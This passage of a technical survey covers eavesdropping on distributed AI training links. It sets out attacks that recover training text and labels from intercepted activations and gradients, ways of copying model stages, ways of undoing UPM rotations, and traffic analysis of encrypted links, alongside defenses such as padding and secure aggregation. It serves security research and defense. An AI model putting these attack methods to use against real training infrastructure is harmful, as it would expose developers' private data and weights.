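The proof covers plain gradient descent, with or without small batches, and assumes exact arithmetic. Real models are mostly trained with AdamW and use rounded numbers, so tests on trained models are important too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts on each of several models and found no two texts with the same activation. Some activations were close, with a smallest distance of 0.001 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.62 in the last layer.

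The SipIt attack recovers a text from left to right. At each position, the attacker knows the earlier tokens, so they run possible next tokens through the layers before the tap and keep the one whose activation matches. This requires the weights of all those layers and the activations of every token, which a pipeline sends anyway. The attack tolerates errors in the activations as long as each is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

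SipIt recovered every token of 100 texts from GPT-2's activations, each text 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per text. It also recovered 50 texts of 10 tokens without error from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. This second test rounded the models' weights, so it does not show what happens when a site rounds the activations before sending them.

SipIt's main practical limit is speed. On Llama, it took 549 seconds per text, or about 55 seconds per token on one GPU. At that rate, recovering a single batch of 4 million tokens would take seven GPU-years, so an eavesdropper could use SipIt to recover a few passages but not the whole dataset.

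Checking a suspected text takes much less computation. The eavesdropper runs it through the same layers once and looks for the resulting activations in the recording. A match would be far stronger evidence than membership tests on gradients and snapshots. The eavesdropper would have to allow for any documents earlier in the same training sequence, since attention may have mixed information from them into the recorded activations.

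### Reading text through 60 layers

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, sped up the search and tested it on much larger models. They studied a setting in which several people run a trained model together, each with some of its layers, and one of them secretly tries to recover the user's prompt from the activations they receive. The researchers did not test training, but the forward pass of a training step produces the same kind of message.

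The attacker knows the weights of all the earlier layers and proceeds in two stages. In the first, they start with random embeddings v and adjust them over 2,000 steps to reduce

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ · Σ (distance from v_i to the nearest real token)²

Here F stands for the earlier layers, A is the intercepted activation, and λ weights the second term. Without that term, the search tends to end at embeddings that produce nearly the right activation but do not correspond to any words.

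In the second stage, the attacker chooses the tokens from left to right. The candidates at each position are the ten tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding and ten to which a separate language model assigns high probability. The attacker runs each candidate through the earlier layers and picks the one whose output best matches the intercepted activation.

With Llama 65B split among four participants, the last participant had to invert 60 layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method, and fully recovered 66% of names and other key terms. Depth offered little protection, since a participant who had to invert only 20 layers recovered 92.0% of the tokens.

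The attacker does not need the exact weights. In another test, the owner had fine-tuned a published model with LoRA. The attacker knew only the published weights and estimated LoRA's added tables along with the text. Accuracy was still 85.4% on Guanaco, a fine-tuned version of Llama 65B.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether adding random noise to the activations or rounding them would stop the attack.

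| Change to the activations | Tokens recovered | Perplexity of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Only 4-bit rounding stopped most of the recovery, and it also ruined the model's output. But this model had not been trained with rounded activations. One trained with 4-bit activations from the start might adapt to them, so the test does not show how much a heavily compressed training pipeline would leak.

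### Recovering fine-tuning data

In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) attacked a pipeline during training. They fine-tuned three published models in a six-stage pipeline and assumed that whoever ran the third stage was spying. That person receives the second stage's activations, and anyone tapping the connection between the two stages would get the same data.

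Their activation inversion attack replaces the search for each token with a trained model:

1. The attacker downloads the published model from which the fine-tuning started.
2. They run public text, in this case from Wikipedia, through its first two stages and save the resulting activations.
3. They train a second model, with 12 layers, to turn these activations back into text.
4. They give it the activations from the private run.

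The attack works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. For the same text, early activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in almost the same direction. Later layers changed more, and the attack was less accurate there.

On three collections of ordinary text, the attack's ROUGE-1 scores were between 88 and 98. Dai and colleagues also tested it on a dataset of invented personal details and counted how many it reproduced exactly.

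| Model | Emails | Phone numbers | Birthdays | Long random identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 100% | 17% |
| Bloom 7B | 62% | 42% | 99% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 16% | 95% | 10% |

Prompting the fine-tuned models for the same details worked much worse, recovering at most 18% of the emails and 1% of the phone numbers. Activations reveal a text whenever the pipeline processes it, while prompting can only recover what the model has memorized.

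Once the attacker has trained the inversion model, inverting an activation takes about as much computation as running an ordinary language model. This makes the attack much better suited than SipIt to large amounts of text. But its success depends heavily on the inversion model's architecture. Models built like Mistral or Qwen did well on the attacker's own data but mostly failed on the private data, whereas one with the target's architecture succeeded.

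All the experiments started from a published model, whose weights an eavesdropper can use to produce matching pairs of text and activations. If a developer pretrains a model from secret random weights, the eavesdropper cannot produce these pairs during training, but could do so later if the developer publishes the finished model. Its early layers should be very similar to those in the last part of the run, when the learning rate is low, so an eavesdropper who stored the traffic might be able to read the text from that period. This has not been tested.

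### What the backward signals add

Backward signals can reveal the right answers without any knowledge of the weights. Suppose a model judges whether a review is positive. It multiplies its final activation h by a list of weights w and turns the result into a probability p. The label y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. With the usual measure of error, the backward signal is

∂L/∂h = (p − y)w

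If w = (2, −1) and p = 0.6, the backward signal is (−0.8, 0.4) for a positive review and (1.2, −0.6) for a negative one. The two signals point in opposite directions whatever w is. An eavesdropper can therefore sort the signals into two groups by direction, and then needs only one example with a known label to tell which group is which.

The length of the signal can also reveal the label. If positive cases are rare, the model usually predicts a low p, so (p − y) is larger in magnitude for positive cases. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) tested both clues on models split between one party with the inputs and another with the labels. Without protection, both clues separated the labels almost perfectly throughout training, even when the attacker used backward signals from the model's first layer.

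*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) extends the idea to splits at any layer. Its attack groups the signals by similarity, so the attacker does not need access to the model's last layer, which some earlier attacks required. An eavesdropper who can read the link has everything this method requires.

Large language models leak labels too. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2-XXL to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The backward signals formed separate groups for the two labels, and so did the activations as training went on. The researchers note that a third party could intercept these messages in transit.

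One proposed defense splits a backward signal g into g + z and g − z, where z is strong random noise, and sends the two parts to different servers. A classifier that saw only one server's part did no better than chance on new examples. But an eavesdropper who taps both lines can recover g by averaging the two parts. In a more general version, the sender combines the parts with secret multipliers, which makes g harder to recover.

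In pretraining, label leakage matters less because the labels are the text itself, and an eavesdropper who can read the activations already has almost all of it. In reinforcement learning, the backward signal could also reveal which answers the model is learning from, even if the eavesdropper can't read them. Common forms of reinforcement learning multiply an answer's backward signal by the difference between the answer's score and the average, so an answer that scores exactly average has a signal of zero, apart from any other terms in the training objective.

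Combining activations and gradients also improves text recovery. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) presents BiSR, an attack that starts with a draft from a trained inversion model, then adjusts it to match the gradients and finally the activations. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the draft keeps the gradient matching from settling on a wrong text. As in the activation inversion attack, the attacker needs to know which published model was fine-tuned.

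### Copying layers that never cross the link

A pipeline does not send the weights, but taps on both sides of a stage record what goes in and what comes out. If the stage were a single linear layer, this would be enough to calculate its weights. Suppose the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) gives (1, −3). Adding the two and halving the result shows that (1, 0) gives (2, 0). Subtracting them and halving shows that (0, 1) gives (1, 3). The layer's table of weights therefore has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). In general, with one token's values in each row of the input table X and the output table Y,

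W = X⁻¹Y

This works with any d tokens whose inputs are independent, where d is the layer's width. For a layer 10,000 values wide, two sequences of 8,000 tokens would normally be enough.

A real stage contains many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so no such formula exists. The eavesdropper would have to train a copy to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The backward signals help because they show how the error responds to changes in the stage's input. Each token then provides 20,000 numbers to match, 10,000 in each direction. If the stage has 250 billion weights, three or four batches provide more numbers than that. As with text recovery from large gradients, the recording probably contains enough information, but the solution is hard to find.

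The stage also changes at every step, so the copy has to keep changing to match it. Recordings from late in the run, when the weights change slowly, would be the most useful. It is unknown how much computation copying a stage would take for a large language model.

With only two sites, an eavesdropper on the link can tap only one side of each stage. Site A's input is the training text, which never crosses the link, and the eavesdropper needs A's weights to recover it from the activations. Many pipelines also have several copies of each stage at different sites. These copies exchange gradients or weights to stay identical, and an eavesdropper who taps those exchanges can add up the stage's updates, as in data parallelism.

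Even with two sites, an eavesdropper who knows the starting weights can also recover the text from the first batch's activations, compute the same training step, and use the updated weights to read the next batch. Repeating the developer's run this way would take as much computation as the original, plus the computation needed to recover the text. The eavesdropper would also need the optimizer's settings, and rounding differences could build up, unlike in a replay of recorded updates. For a large pretraining run, the cost would deter almost everyone. Fine-tuning a published model is much cheaper, so there the eavesdropper could end up with both the private data and a close imitation of the private model.

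### Unextractable Protocol Models

Pluralis needs to keep the weights secret even from the people who train the model, so that nobody can use the finished model without paying. Each participant holds one stage, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) to make stages collected at different times incompatible.

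At intervals, two neighboring stages agree on a random matrix T that has an inverse. The first stage builds T into its last weights, and the second builds the inverse, T⁻¹, into its first weights. The two cancel out:

(hT)(T⁻¹U) = hU

For example, suppose the activation passed between the stages is h = (1, 2) and the second stage's first weights are U = (3, −1). Their dot product is 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives h = (−2, 1) and U = (1, 3), and their dot product is still 1. But combining the old first stage with the new second stage gives 1·1 + 2·3 = 7.

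Each layer adds its output to its input, so a rotation at one end of a stage also has to fit the rotation at the other end. A thief therefore needs all the stages from nearly the same moment. With 10 stages and 10 copies of each, a thief who controls one computer in a thousand would almost certainly succeed without the rotations. Over 1,000 rotations, the paper's formula gives that thief less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

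Long and colleagues also tried to repair a mismatched model by training it further. They made every layer of Llama 3.2 1B incompatible with its neighbors, then trained the model on web text. Its perplexity started above 60,000, about the same as for random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

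Training three sizes of GPT-2 with the rotations gave almost the same final error as training without them and took 1.6% more time. The method does not work with AdamW, because AdamW's average of squared gradients loses the signs needed to rotate it. Long and colleagues used the Muon optimizer instead. They ran all their tests on single machines, not over a real network, and did not examine leaks through timing or other side channels. They also assume that most participants are honest, and warn that weights nobody can inspect are harder to check for safety.

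This attacker is a participant who holds real weights from different times. A passive eavesdropper holds no weights but may tap every boundary at once. If it does, the inputs and outputs it records for each stage come from the same period and are consistent with each other, so the rotations do not stop it from training copies of the stages.

The eavesdropper can also undo the rotations, because the first stage sends each T to the second over the network. For a model 10,000 values wide, T has 100 million entries. An eavesdropper who has recorded every T can convert the entire recording to its original form by multiplying later activations by the inverses in reverse order. This does not contradict the results of Long and colleagues, who assume that participants communicate over secure connections, but it means that UPMs rely on encryption to keep out eavesdroppers.

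The 60% figure does not apply even if the eavesdropper misses some of the matrices, because the repair test used only ordinary text, while an eavesdropper has matching inputs and outputs for each stage. After an unknown rotation, a copied stage mainly needs new matrices at its two ends, and learning these should take far less work than relearning the stage.

Participants can also solve for a missing rotation if they see the activations for the same input before and after it. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same data rarely repeats and the weights change during training. Repeated inputs are more likely once a model is in use, because many services put the same instructions before every user's question.

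Rotating the backward signals does not prevent label leakage while the same rotation is in use. The rotation changes the direction of every signal but preserves the signals' lengths and the angles between them, so signals with the same label still form a group.

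## What does encrypted traffic still reveal?

If the sites encrypt everything they send, an eavesdropper who can't decrypt the messages sees only their length, timing and direction. That is enough to estimate the size of many models and to follow much of a training run.

### From volume to model size

Suppose N sites use a ring all-reduce to combine updates with P entries of b bytes each. Over the ring's two phases, each site sends 2(N − 1) chunks of Pb/N bytes, which is a volume of

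V = 2(N − 1)/N · P · b

NVIDIA's benchmark for its communication library uses the same factor, as a thread on the company's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, shows. An eavesdropper who has measured V can solve for the number of weights:

P = V · N / (2(N − 1) · b)

With two sites, the factor 2(N − 1)/N equals 1, so V is the size of the update. If 2 terabytes cross the link in each direction per round, only the number format remains unknown.

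| Bits per entry | Weights in the model |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 trillion |
| 16 | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion |

Developers use only a few number formats, so one more clue may be enough to identify the format and the number of weights. For instance, the sites may copy the starting weights over the same link. If that one-way transfer is 2 terabytes and each later exchange is 0.5 terabytes, the updates use a quarter as many bits per weight as the copy. These sizes fit a model with a trillion weights, copied at 16 bits per weight and updated at 4. They also fit a model with half a trillion weights, copied at 32 bits and updated at 8, but developers rarely have a reason to send a starting copy at 32 bits.

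Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, checked the formula by training a model with about 50 million weights on four GPUs. The formula predicts 1.51 gigabytes per GPU over ten steps, and the communication library logged 1.59. Someone who knew only the logged volume, the number of GPUs and the 16-bit format would have estimated 53 million weights. The logs exclude packet headers and the bytes that encryption adds, so a measurement on a real link would be a few percent higher.

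### What blurs the estimate

Compression causes the largest errors in estimates of model size. In the Covenant-72B run, each site's message was about 2 gigabytes per round for a model with 72 billion weights. An eavesdropper who took this for an uncompressed 16-bit update would estimate 1 billion weights. Comparing uploads with downloads can hint at the mistake. In an all-reduce, a site sends as much as it receives, but in the Covenant-72B run, each site uploaded one message and downloaded those of the others. Downloads many times larger than uploads therefore suggest this kind of exchange, and the ratio shows roughly how many other sites are taking part.

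An eavesdropper who measures a single burst will underestimate the size of an update that is sent in fragments. Streaming DiLoCo divided its model into eight fragments, so a single burst contained about an eighth of the update. The eavesdropper has to add up the bursts over a full cycle, and the cycle is hard to see if all the fragments are the same size. A fragment of unusual size, such as one that includes the embedding table, would mark where each cycle begins.

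Fully sharded training has the opposite effect. The machines gather the weights before the forward pass, often gather them again before the backward pass, and then combine the gradients. Each operation moves (N − 1)/N times the size of the model. With all three operations, training a model with a trillion 16-bit weights across two sites would send 3 terabytes per step in each direction. Someone who assumed an all-reduce would estimate 1.5 trillion weights.

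If every site holds all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the volume of traffic reveals the total number of weights (671 billion for DeepSeek-V3), not the number each token uses (37 billion). If the sites divide the experts between them, most of the experts' gradients never cross the link, and the sites send each other activations for individual tokens instead. Borzyk measured 4.1 times as much traffic from this kind of training as the theoretical formula predicted.

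The volume of pipeline traffic depends on the number of tokens, the width of the layers and the bytes per value, not on the number of weights. In the earlier example, 4 million tokens, a width of 10,000 and 2 bytes per value produced 80 gigabytes per step. Eight million tokens and a width of 5,000 would produce the same volume. An eavesdropper can at least recognize a pipeline, because it sends many messages of equal size throughout the step, whereas data parallelism usually produces one large exchange toward the end.

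### The rhythm of a run

When the sites exchange gradients at every step, the time between bursts is the length of a step. In plain DiLoCo, bursts come once per round. Dividing the length of a round by the length of a step gives the number of local steps, but an observer can't measure the step length from this traffic because the local steps send nothing over the link.

The eavesdropper may find out how long a step takes in other ways. Some DiLoCo runs begin with a period of ordinary data parallelism, which reveals the step time directly if that traffic crosses the link. The timing of fragments can also reveal it. With 100 local steps and eight fragments, some gaps between bursts must last 12 steps and others 13, because 100 divided by 8 is 12.5. If the gaps are 120 and 130 seconds, one step takes 10 seconds. The fragment method works only if the steps take nearly equal time and the fragments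 leave on schedule.

Knowing the step length also helps to estimate how much text the model has processed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so a batch contains about

tokens per step = C · t / (6P)

where t is the step length and C is the number of useful operations per second that the sites perform together. Construction permits or electricity use might reveal roughly how many chips a site has. For example, 6,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training a dense trillion-weight model with 10-second steps, would process about 4 million tokens per step. For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active weights. Using DeepSeek-V3's total in its place would make the estimate 18 times too low.

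Changes in the rhythm mark events in the run. The following readings are deductions from how the training systems work, not experimental results.

| Event | Sign on the link | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The developer increases the batch size | Longer steps, same volume per step | Slower or fewer chips |
| A site saves a checkpoint elsewhere | A large one-way transfer at regular intervals | Any other large backup |
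| A site fails and returns | Silence, often a one-way transfer, then the old rhythm | Planned maintenance |
| Pretraining gives way to reinforcement learning | Equal two-way bursts end; large messages go one way and small ones come back | Delivery of the model to customer-facing servers |
| The run ends | The bursts stop for good | A long pause, or a move to a single site |

Checkpoints are easy to recognize by their size. A checkpoint that stores the weights and AdamW's two averages at 32 bits is six times as large as a 16-bit gradient. If training stops while the machines save a checkpoint, the eavesdropper will also see a regular pause in traffic, even if the checkpoint never leaves the site.

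In reinforcement learning, the small messages are the rollout machines' answers, which take only a few bytes per token. If the trainer sends both full snapshots and patches, an eavesdropper can estimate the model's size from a snapshot and the rough share of changed weights from a patch.

### What lengths and times cannot show

If every message has a fixed length and every step takes the same time, two training runs with the same model, machines and schedule but different texts produce encrypted recordings that look alike. No analysis of the recordings can tell which texts belong to which run. The same reasoning applies to the weights and the loss. A list of start times and lengths for 2,000 DiLoCo rounds fits in 32 kilobytes, which is far too small to hold the 2 terabytes that a trillion 16-bit weights take up. Developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint after the loss rises sharply,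 but the traffic this produces looks much like recovery from a broken machine.

Encrypted traffic still reveals something about a message's content when the message's length depends on that content. Patches in reinforcement learning are longer when more weights have changed, so their lengths give a crude measure of how fast the model is changing. PULSELoCo's updates vary in length in the same way, while SparseLoCo avoids this leak by sending a fixed number of entries. If the traffic per answer from the rollout machines grows over several weeks, the model is probably writing longer answers, though the eavesdropper cannot see what they are about.

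### Training timelines from flow records

The best evidence on timing comes from a cloud provider that wanted to find slow machines without access to its customers' settings. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that reconstructs training runs from records of network flows, where a flow is a series of packets from one address to another. Each record contains the start time, duration, size, source address, destination address and the switches along the way. It contains nothing from inside the messages. The system works in three stages:

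1. It groups GPUs that communicate with each other, then merges groups that share the same set of machines. One minute of records from 2,880 GPUs was enough to find all 19 training jobs.
2. It divides the flows between each pair of GPUs into training steps by looking for sudden changes in the gaps between them. If a pair's flows within a step usually have a single size, the system labels the pair as pipeline traffic. If they have several sizes, it labels the pair as data parallelism.
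3. It treats the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a training step and builds a timeline for every GPU.

For five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the second stage classified 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of records. Accuracy rose to 100% with the added rule that if GPU A shares data-parallel traffic with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. In a separate job of the same size, Jiang and colleagues found that the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's logs and measurements by no more than 0.3%.

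The system never uses message contents, so encrypting them would not affect any of this, but hiding the addresses would. If the machines encrypt their own traffic but leave the addresses readable, an eavesdropper can still separate the flows. If a gateway at each site puts all the traffic into one encrypted tunnel, the eavesdropper sees only the gateways' addresses and a single combined stream. The first two stages would then fail, at least in their present form. The step boundaries would probably still be detectable, since they come from gaps between bursts, and thousands of GPUs in a synchronous run finish their steps together. Several jobs on the same link would be harder to separate.

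Jiang and colleagues do not discuss encryption. Their system also uses the provider's map of which GPUs are in which machine and records from switches throughout the cluster, which an eavesdropper would lack. A tap on the long link catches only the traffic between sites, so for a DiLoCo run it would show the rounds but not the local steps.

### Recognizing the type of model

Researchers at George Mason University and their collaborators have tried to identify the type of neural network in federated learning from traffic patterns alone. They mainly try to distinguish convolutional networks (CNNs), mostly used for images, from recurrent networks (RNNs), used for sequences such as sensor readings. They train an ordinary classifier on statistics from labeled traffic recordings, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets, then test it on new recordings.

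In the first experiment in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) ran the server and all the participants on one PC. They trained three classifiers on 16 recordings, some of which included web browsing as background noise, and tested them on 23 others. One classifier got all 23 right and the other two made one mistake each. They warn that with so few recordings, the classifiers probably learned details specific to their setup.

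*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used real devices, recording encrypted Wi-Fi traffic between a server and three participants: a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. With recordings of about five minutes, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs. When the test included architectures absent from the training recordings, the scores fell to about 0.91 and 0.88.

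An outsider cannot see individual packets in a 5G network, but the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that specify which device may send or receive, when, and how much. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) used these messages to distinguish CNNs, RNNs and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with an average F1 score of 0.93 over the three classes. However, its classifier mistook 89% of the traffic that belonged to none of these classes for one of them.

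| Study | Classes | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain | CNN, RNN | One PC, 23 test recordings | 96–100% accuracy |
| Shuvo and colleagues (FLARE) | CNN, RNN | Encrypted Wi-Fi, three devices | F1 of 0.98–0.99; 0.88–0.91 with unfamiliar architectures |
| Shuvo and colleagues (FLINT) | CNN, RNN, transformer | 5G scheduling messages, three devices | F1 of 0.93 |

The conditions in these studies differ greatly from those on a link between data centers. The devices trained small models whose updates are megabytes in size, while a site in a large run may send terabytes. In the two studies from 2025, the CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences, so the classifiers may have relied on differences in task or model size as much as architecture. Telling CNNs from RNNs is also of little use for large language models, since nearly all of them are transformers. And a classifier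 needs labeled recordings of similar runs, which outsiders rarely have for the largest models. However, traffic on a dedicated fiber could be easier to classify, because it is mixed with little unrelated traffic and its timing is steadier than on a wireless network.

For a language model, an eavesdropper would rather know the number of layers and their width. Fully sharded training might reveal both, because the machines fetch the weights one layer, or one group of layers, at a time. If each layer's fetch appears as a separate burst, the number of bursts in a pass gives the number of layers, and the size of a burst gives the number of weights per layer. The earlier formula for a Llama-style layer then gives the width, if the eavesdropper assumes a typical shape for the feed-forward part. Training software often fetches the next layer before it has finished with the current one, which would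 blur the bursts together.

### Telling training from inference

Some researchers want to use the same signals openly, to verify agreements that restrict the training of new AI models. An inspector would check that a data center serves existing models (inference) and does not train new ones. The inspector would not need to read any messages, so the operator could keep its traffic encrypted.

The method relies on training sending far more data than answering questions does. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate this difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its gradient is 1.342 terabytes at 16 bits. With 10-second training steps, each group of machines that holds a copy of the model would have to send more than 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that only answers questions produces at most about 720,000 tokens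 per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at 2 bytes per token.

They tested the idea on two machines with two GPUs each. Training language models with up to 8 billion weights produced 2–3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines. Answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images produced up to 700. They then tried to evade detection by training with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the link was idle most of the time, but the regular bursts still reached 150–200 megabytes per second, far above the alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second.

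The test was small, and the measuring software sampled only every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that loading a model onto the machines sets off the alarm, although this transfer is rare and goes in only one direction. Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the method because it consists largely of inference. LoRA fine-tuning also produces much less traffic than full training because it changes only small added matrices.

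Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes to limit the traffic as well as measure it. Operators would divide their chips into groups just large enough to serve an existing model, and a device at the edge of each group would cap the group's outside traffic at 1 gigabit per second. A router would send each request to a random group, so that the stages of a training pipeline could not easily reach each other. The company estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights under these limits would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. It produced this estimate with an AI model and has not yet built or tested the system.

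### Padding and constant-rate traffic

An operator can pad messages to a standard length to hide their size. Padding each message to the next power of two lets an eavesdropper determine its original size only to within a factor of two, and at most doubles the traffic. The timing stays visible. In FLINT, Shuvo and colleagues padded each update to 5 or 10 megabytes, after compressing it where necessary, and their classifier still identified 79.8% of the padded samples. The classifier recognized none of the CNNs at 5 megabytes, 85% of them at 10, and every RNN at both sizes. The padding added 14–89% to the traffic. The test did not include transformers.

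To hide the timing as well, the sender must constantly transmit packets of one size at a fixed rate, filling them with meaningless data when it has nothing to send. Encryption makes the real and the meaningless packets look the same.

IPsec and MACsec, the usual encryption standards for network links, can both hide traffic patterns. IPsec encrypts internet packets, typically between gateways at the edge of each site, and has long allowed padding and dummy packets. A 2023 extension, RFC 9347, cuts up and combines the real packets to fill a steady stream of equal-sized ones. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between neighboring devices. Its basic form leaves the length and timing of each frame visible, but another 2023 extension, IEEE 802.1AEdk, can carry the frames inside a constant stream. Operators have to choose these modes, so a link that uses IPsec or MACsec may still reveal its traffic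 pattern.

Padding traffic to a constant rate adds more overhead when the real traffic is burstier. Suppose the sites have to exchange V bytes within t seconds, once every T seconds. The constant rate has to be at least V/t, so the link carries at least V · T/t bytes per period, which is T/t times the real traffic. The table applies this to a trillion-weight model with 16-bit updates and 10-second steps.

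| Type of exchange | Real data, each direction | Time allowed for sending | Constant rate | Padded traffic relative to real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo with 100 local steps; sites wait for the exchange | 2 TB every 1,000 s | 20 s | 100 GB/s | 50 times |
| The same in eight fragments, each up to 10 steps late | 250 GB every 125 s | 100 s | 2.5 GB/s | 1.25 times |
| Gradients at every step, sent during the backward pass | 2 TB every 10 s | 6.7 s | 300 GB/s | 1.5 times |

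DiLoCo needs the most extra traffic to hide its exchanges if the sites stop and wait for each one. Over 2,000 rounds, the link would carry 200 petabytes in each direction instead of 4. Spreading each exchange over the following steps removes most of this extra traffic, and Douillard and colleagues found that updates up to 10 steps late barely harmed the model. Developers who already exchange updates in fragments so they can use slower links would need little extra traffic to keep the rate constant.

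The extra volume does not always cost money. An operator with its own fiber has already paid for the full capacity, so dummy packets only take up unused capacity. On a shared or rented link, they displace other traffic or add to the bill.

Even a constant stream reveals its rate, which sets an upper limit on how much data the sites can be exchanging. If the rate is only slightly above the real average, like the 2.5 gigabytes per second in the table, an eavesdropper can still estimate total traffic fairly closely, but not how it divides into rounds. A higher rate hides more but uses more bandwidth. The operator also has to keep the stream running before and after training, or the eavesdropper could tell when the run started and ended.

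Constant-rate traffic would also defeat an inspector who only watches the link, because the traffic would look the same whether the data center was serving customers or training a model. A traffic cap avoids this conflict, because padding cannot make training fit through a link that is too slow for it. An operator could fill the link with dummy data up to the cap and still show that large-scale training is impractical there.

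## Which protections hide the weights, and which hide only the training data?

Constant-rate traffic hides when the sites communicate and how much they send. Researchers in federated learning mostly protect the contents of updates with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the participants' updates, and differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example. Neither hides the weights from someone who can read the traffic, because every site has to receive and apply the combined update. Encryption hides the weights and everything else in the messages, unless someone gets the keys or breaks into the machines at either end.

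### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known form of secure aggregation in 2017. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. When a central server adds the messages together, the masks cancel and the sum of the updates remains.

Suppose sites A, B and C want to add up their updates for one weight, which are 5, 8 and 4. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 108 becomes 8. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 72, and B and C share 56.

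| Site | Update | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 31 + 72 = 108 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 − 31 + 56 = 33 | 33 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 72 − 56 = −124 | 76 |

The messages add up to 117, which wraps around to 17, the sum of the three updates. Because of the wrapping, A's message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever A's update is, so the message alone reveals nothing about that update. A real system rounds the updates to whole numbers and wraps at a much larger number, so that the true total always fits.

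Each pair of sites uses a key exchange, which gives both sites the same secret seed without letting a listener calculate it. Both sites then expand the seed into a separate mask for every weight, so they do not send each other the masks.

The 2020 paper *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* tested how well masks protect a single participant's messages from an attacker trying to pick out the images that participant had trained on. The attacker's picks were correct 61–70% of the time without masks and about 50% of the time with them, which is no better than guessing.

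But an eavesdropper who records all three messages can add them up as the server does. The sites use the result, 17, to update the shared model, so replaying the totals gives the same weights as it would without masks. The same is true if the sites use a ring all-reduce instead of a server, because the remaining masks cancel when the last site adds its share, and the finished totals then travel round the ring in readable form.

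### A second mask for sites that drop out

If C fails before it sends its message, the masks it shares with A and B do not cancel. The messages from A and B add up to 41, although their updates add up to 13. The difference of 28 is the sum of C's two masks, 72 and 56, after wrapping. To prepare for this, each site gives the others encrypted pieces of the secret key used to generate its masks. If C drops out, the remaining sites send the server their pieces of C's key, and the server rebuilds the two masks and subtracts them.

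But if C was only slow, its message arrives after the server has learned both masks. The server can then calculate 76 + 72 + 56 = 204, which wraps to 4, C's private update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues had each site also add a personal mask that it chooses itself. With personal masks of 15 for A, 40 for B and 67 for C, the messages become 23, 73 and 43.

The sites also share pieces of their personal masks. In a final round of unmasking messages, they reveal the personal masks of sites whose messages arrived and the pairwise masks of sites that dropped out, but never both for the same site. If all three messages arrive, the server subtracts 15 + 40 + 67 = 122 from 139 and gets 17. If C's message arrives too late, the server can remove its pairwise masks, but that leaves 71, which is C's update plus a personal mask the server does not know.

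With personal masks, the recorded uploads no longer add up to the total, so the eavesdropper also needs the unmasking messages. If the sites send these in readable form, the eavesdropper can remove the masks as the server does. If the sites encrypt them, the uploads are useless on their own. However, the server still has to send every site the total or the new weights, and an eavesdropper who can read that message does not need the uploads.

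Some systems hide the total from the server as well. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes one where only the participating drug companies learn the combined model. A simple way to do this is for all sites to add the same mask, which only they know. With three sites and a mask of 20, the server gets 77 instead of 17, and each site subtracts 60 to recover the total. An eavesdropper cannot read the total either, but the mask is effectively an encryption key, and anyone who steals it can recover the total.

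### What the sum reveals about each participant

Secure aggregation guarantees that the masked messages reveal nothing about individual updates beyond their sum. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, studied how much the sum itself reveals. For N participants who each compute a gradient on B examples, they proved that one round reveals at most this many bits about any participant's update:

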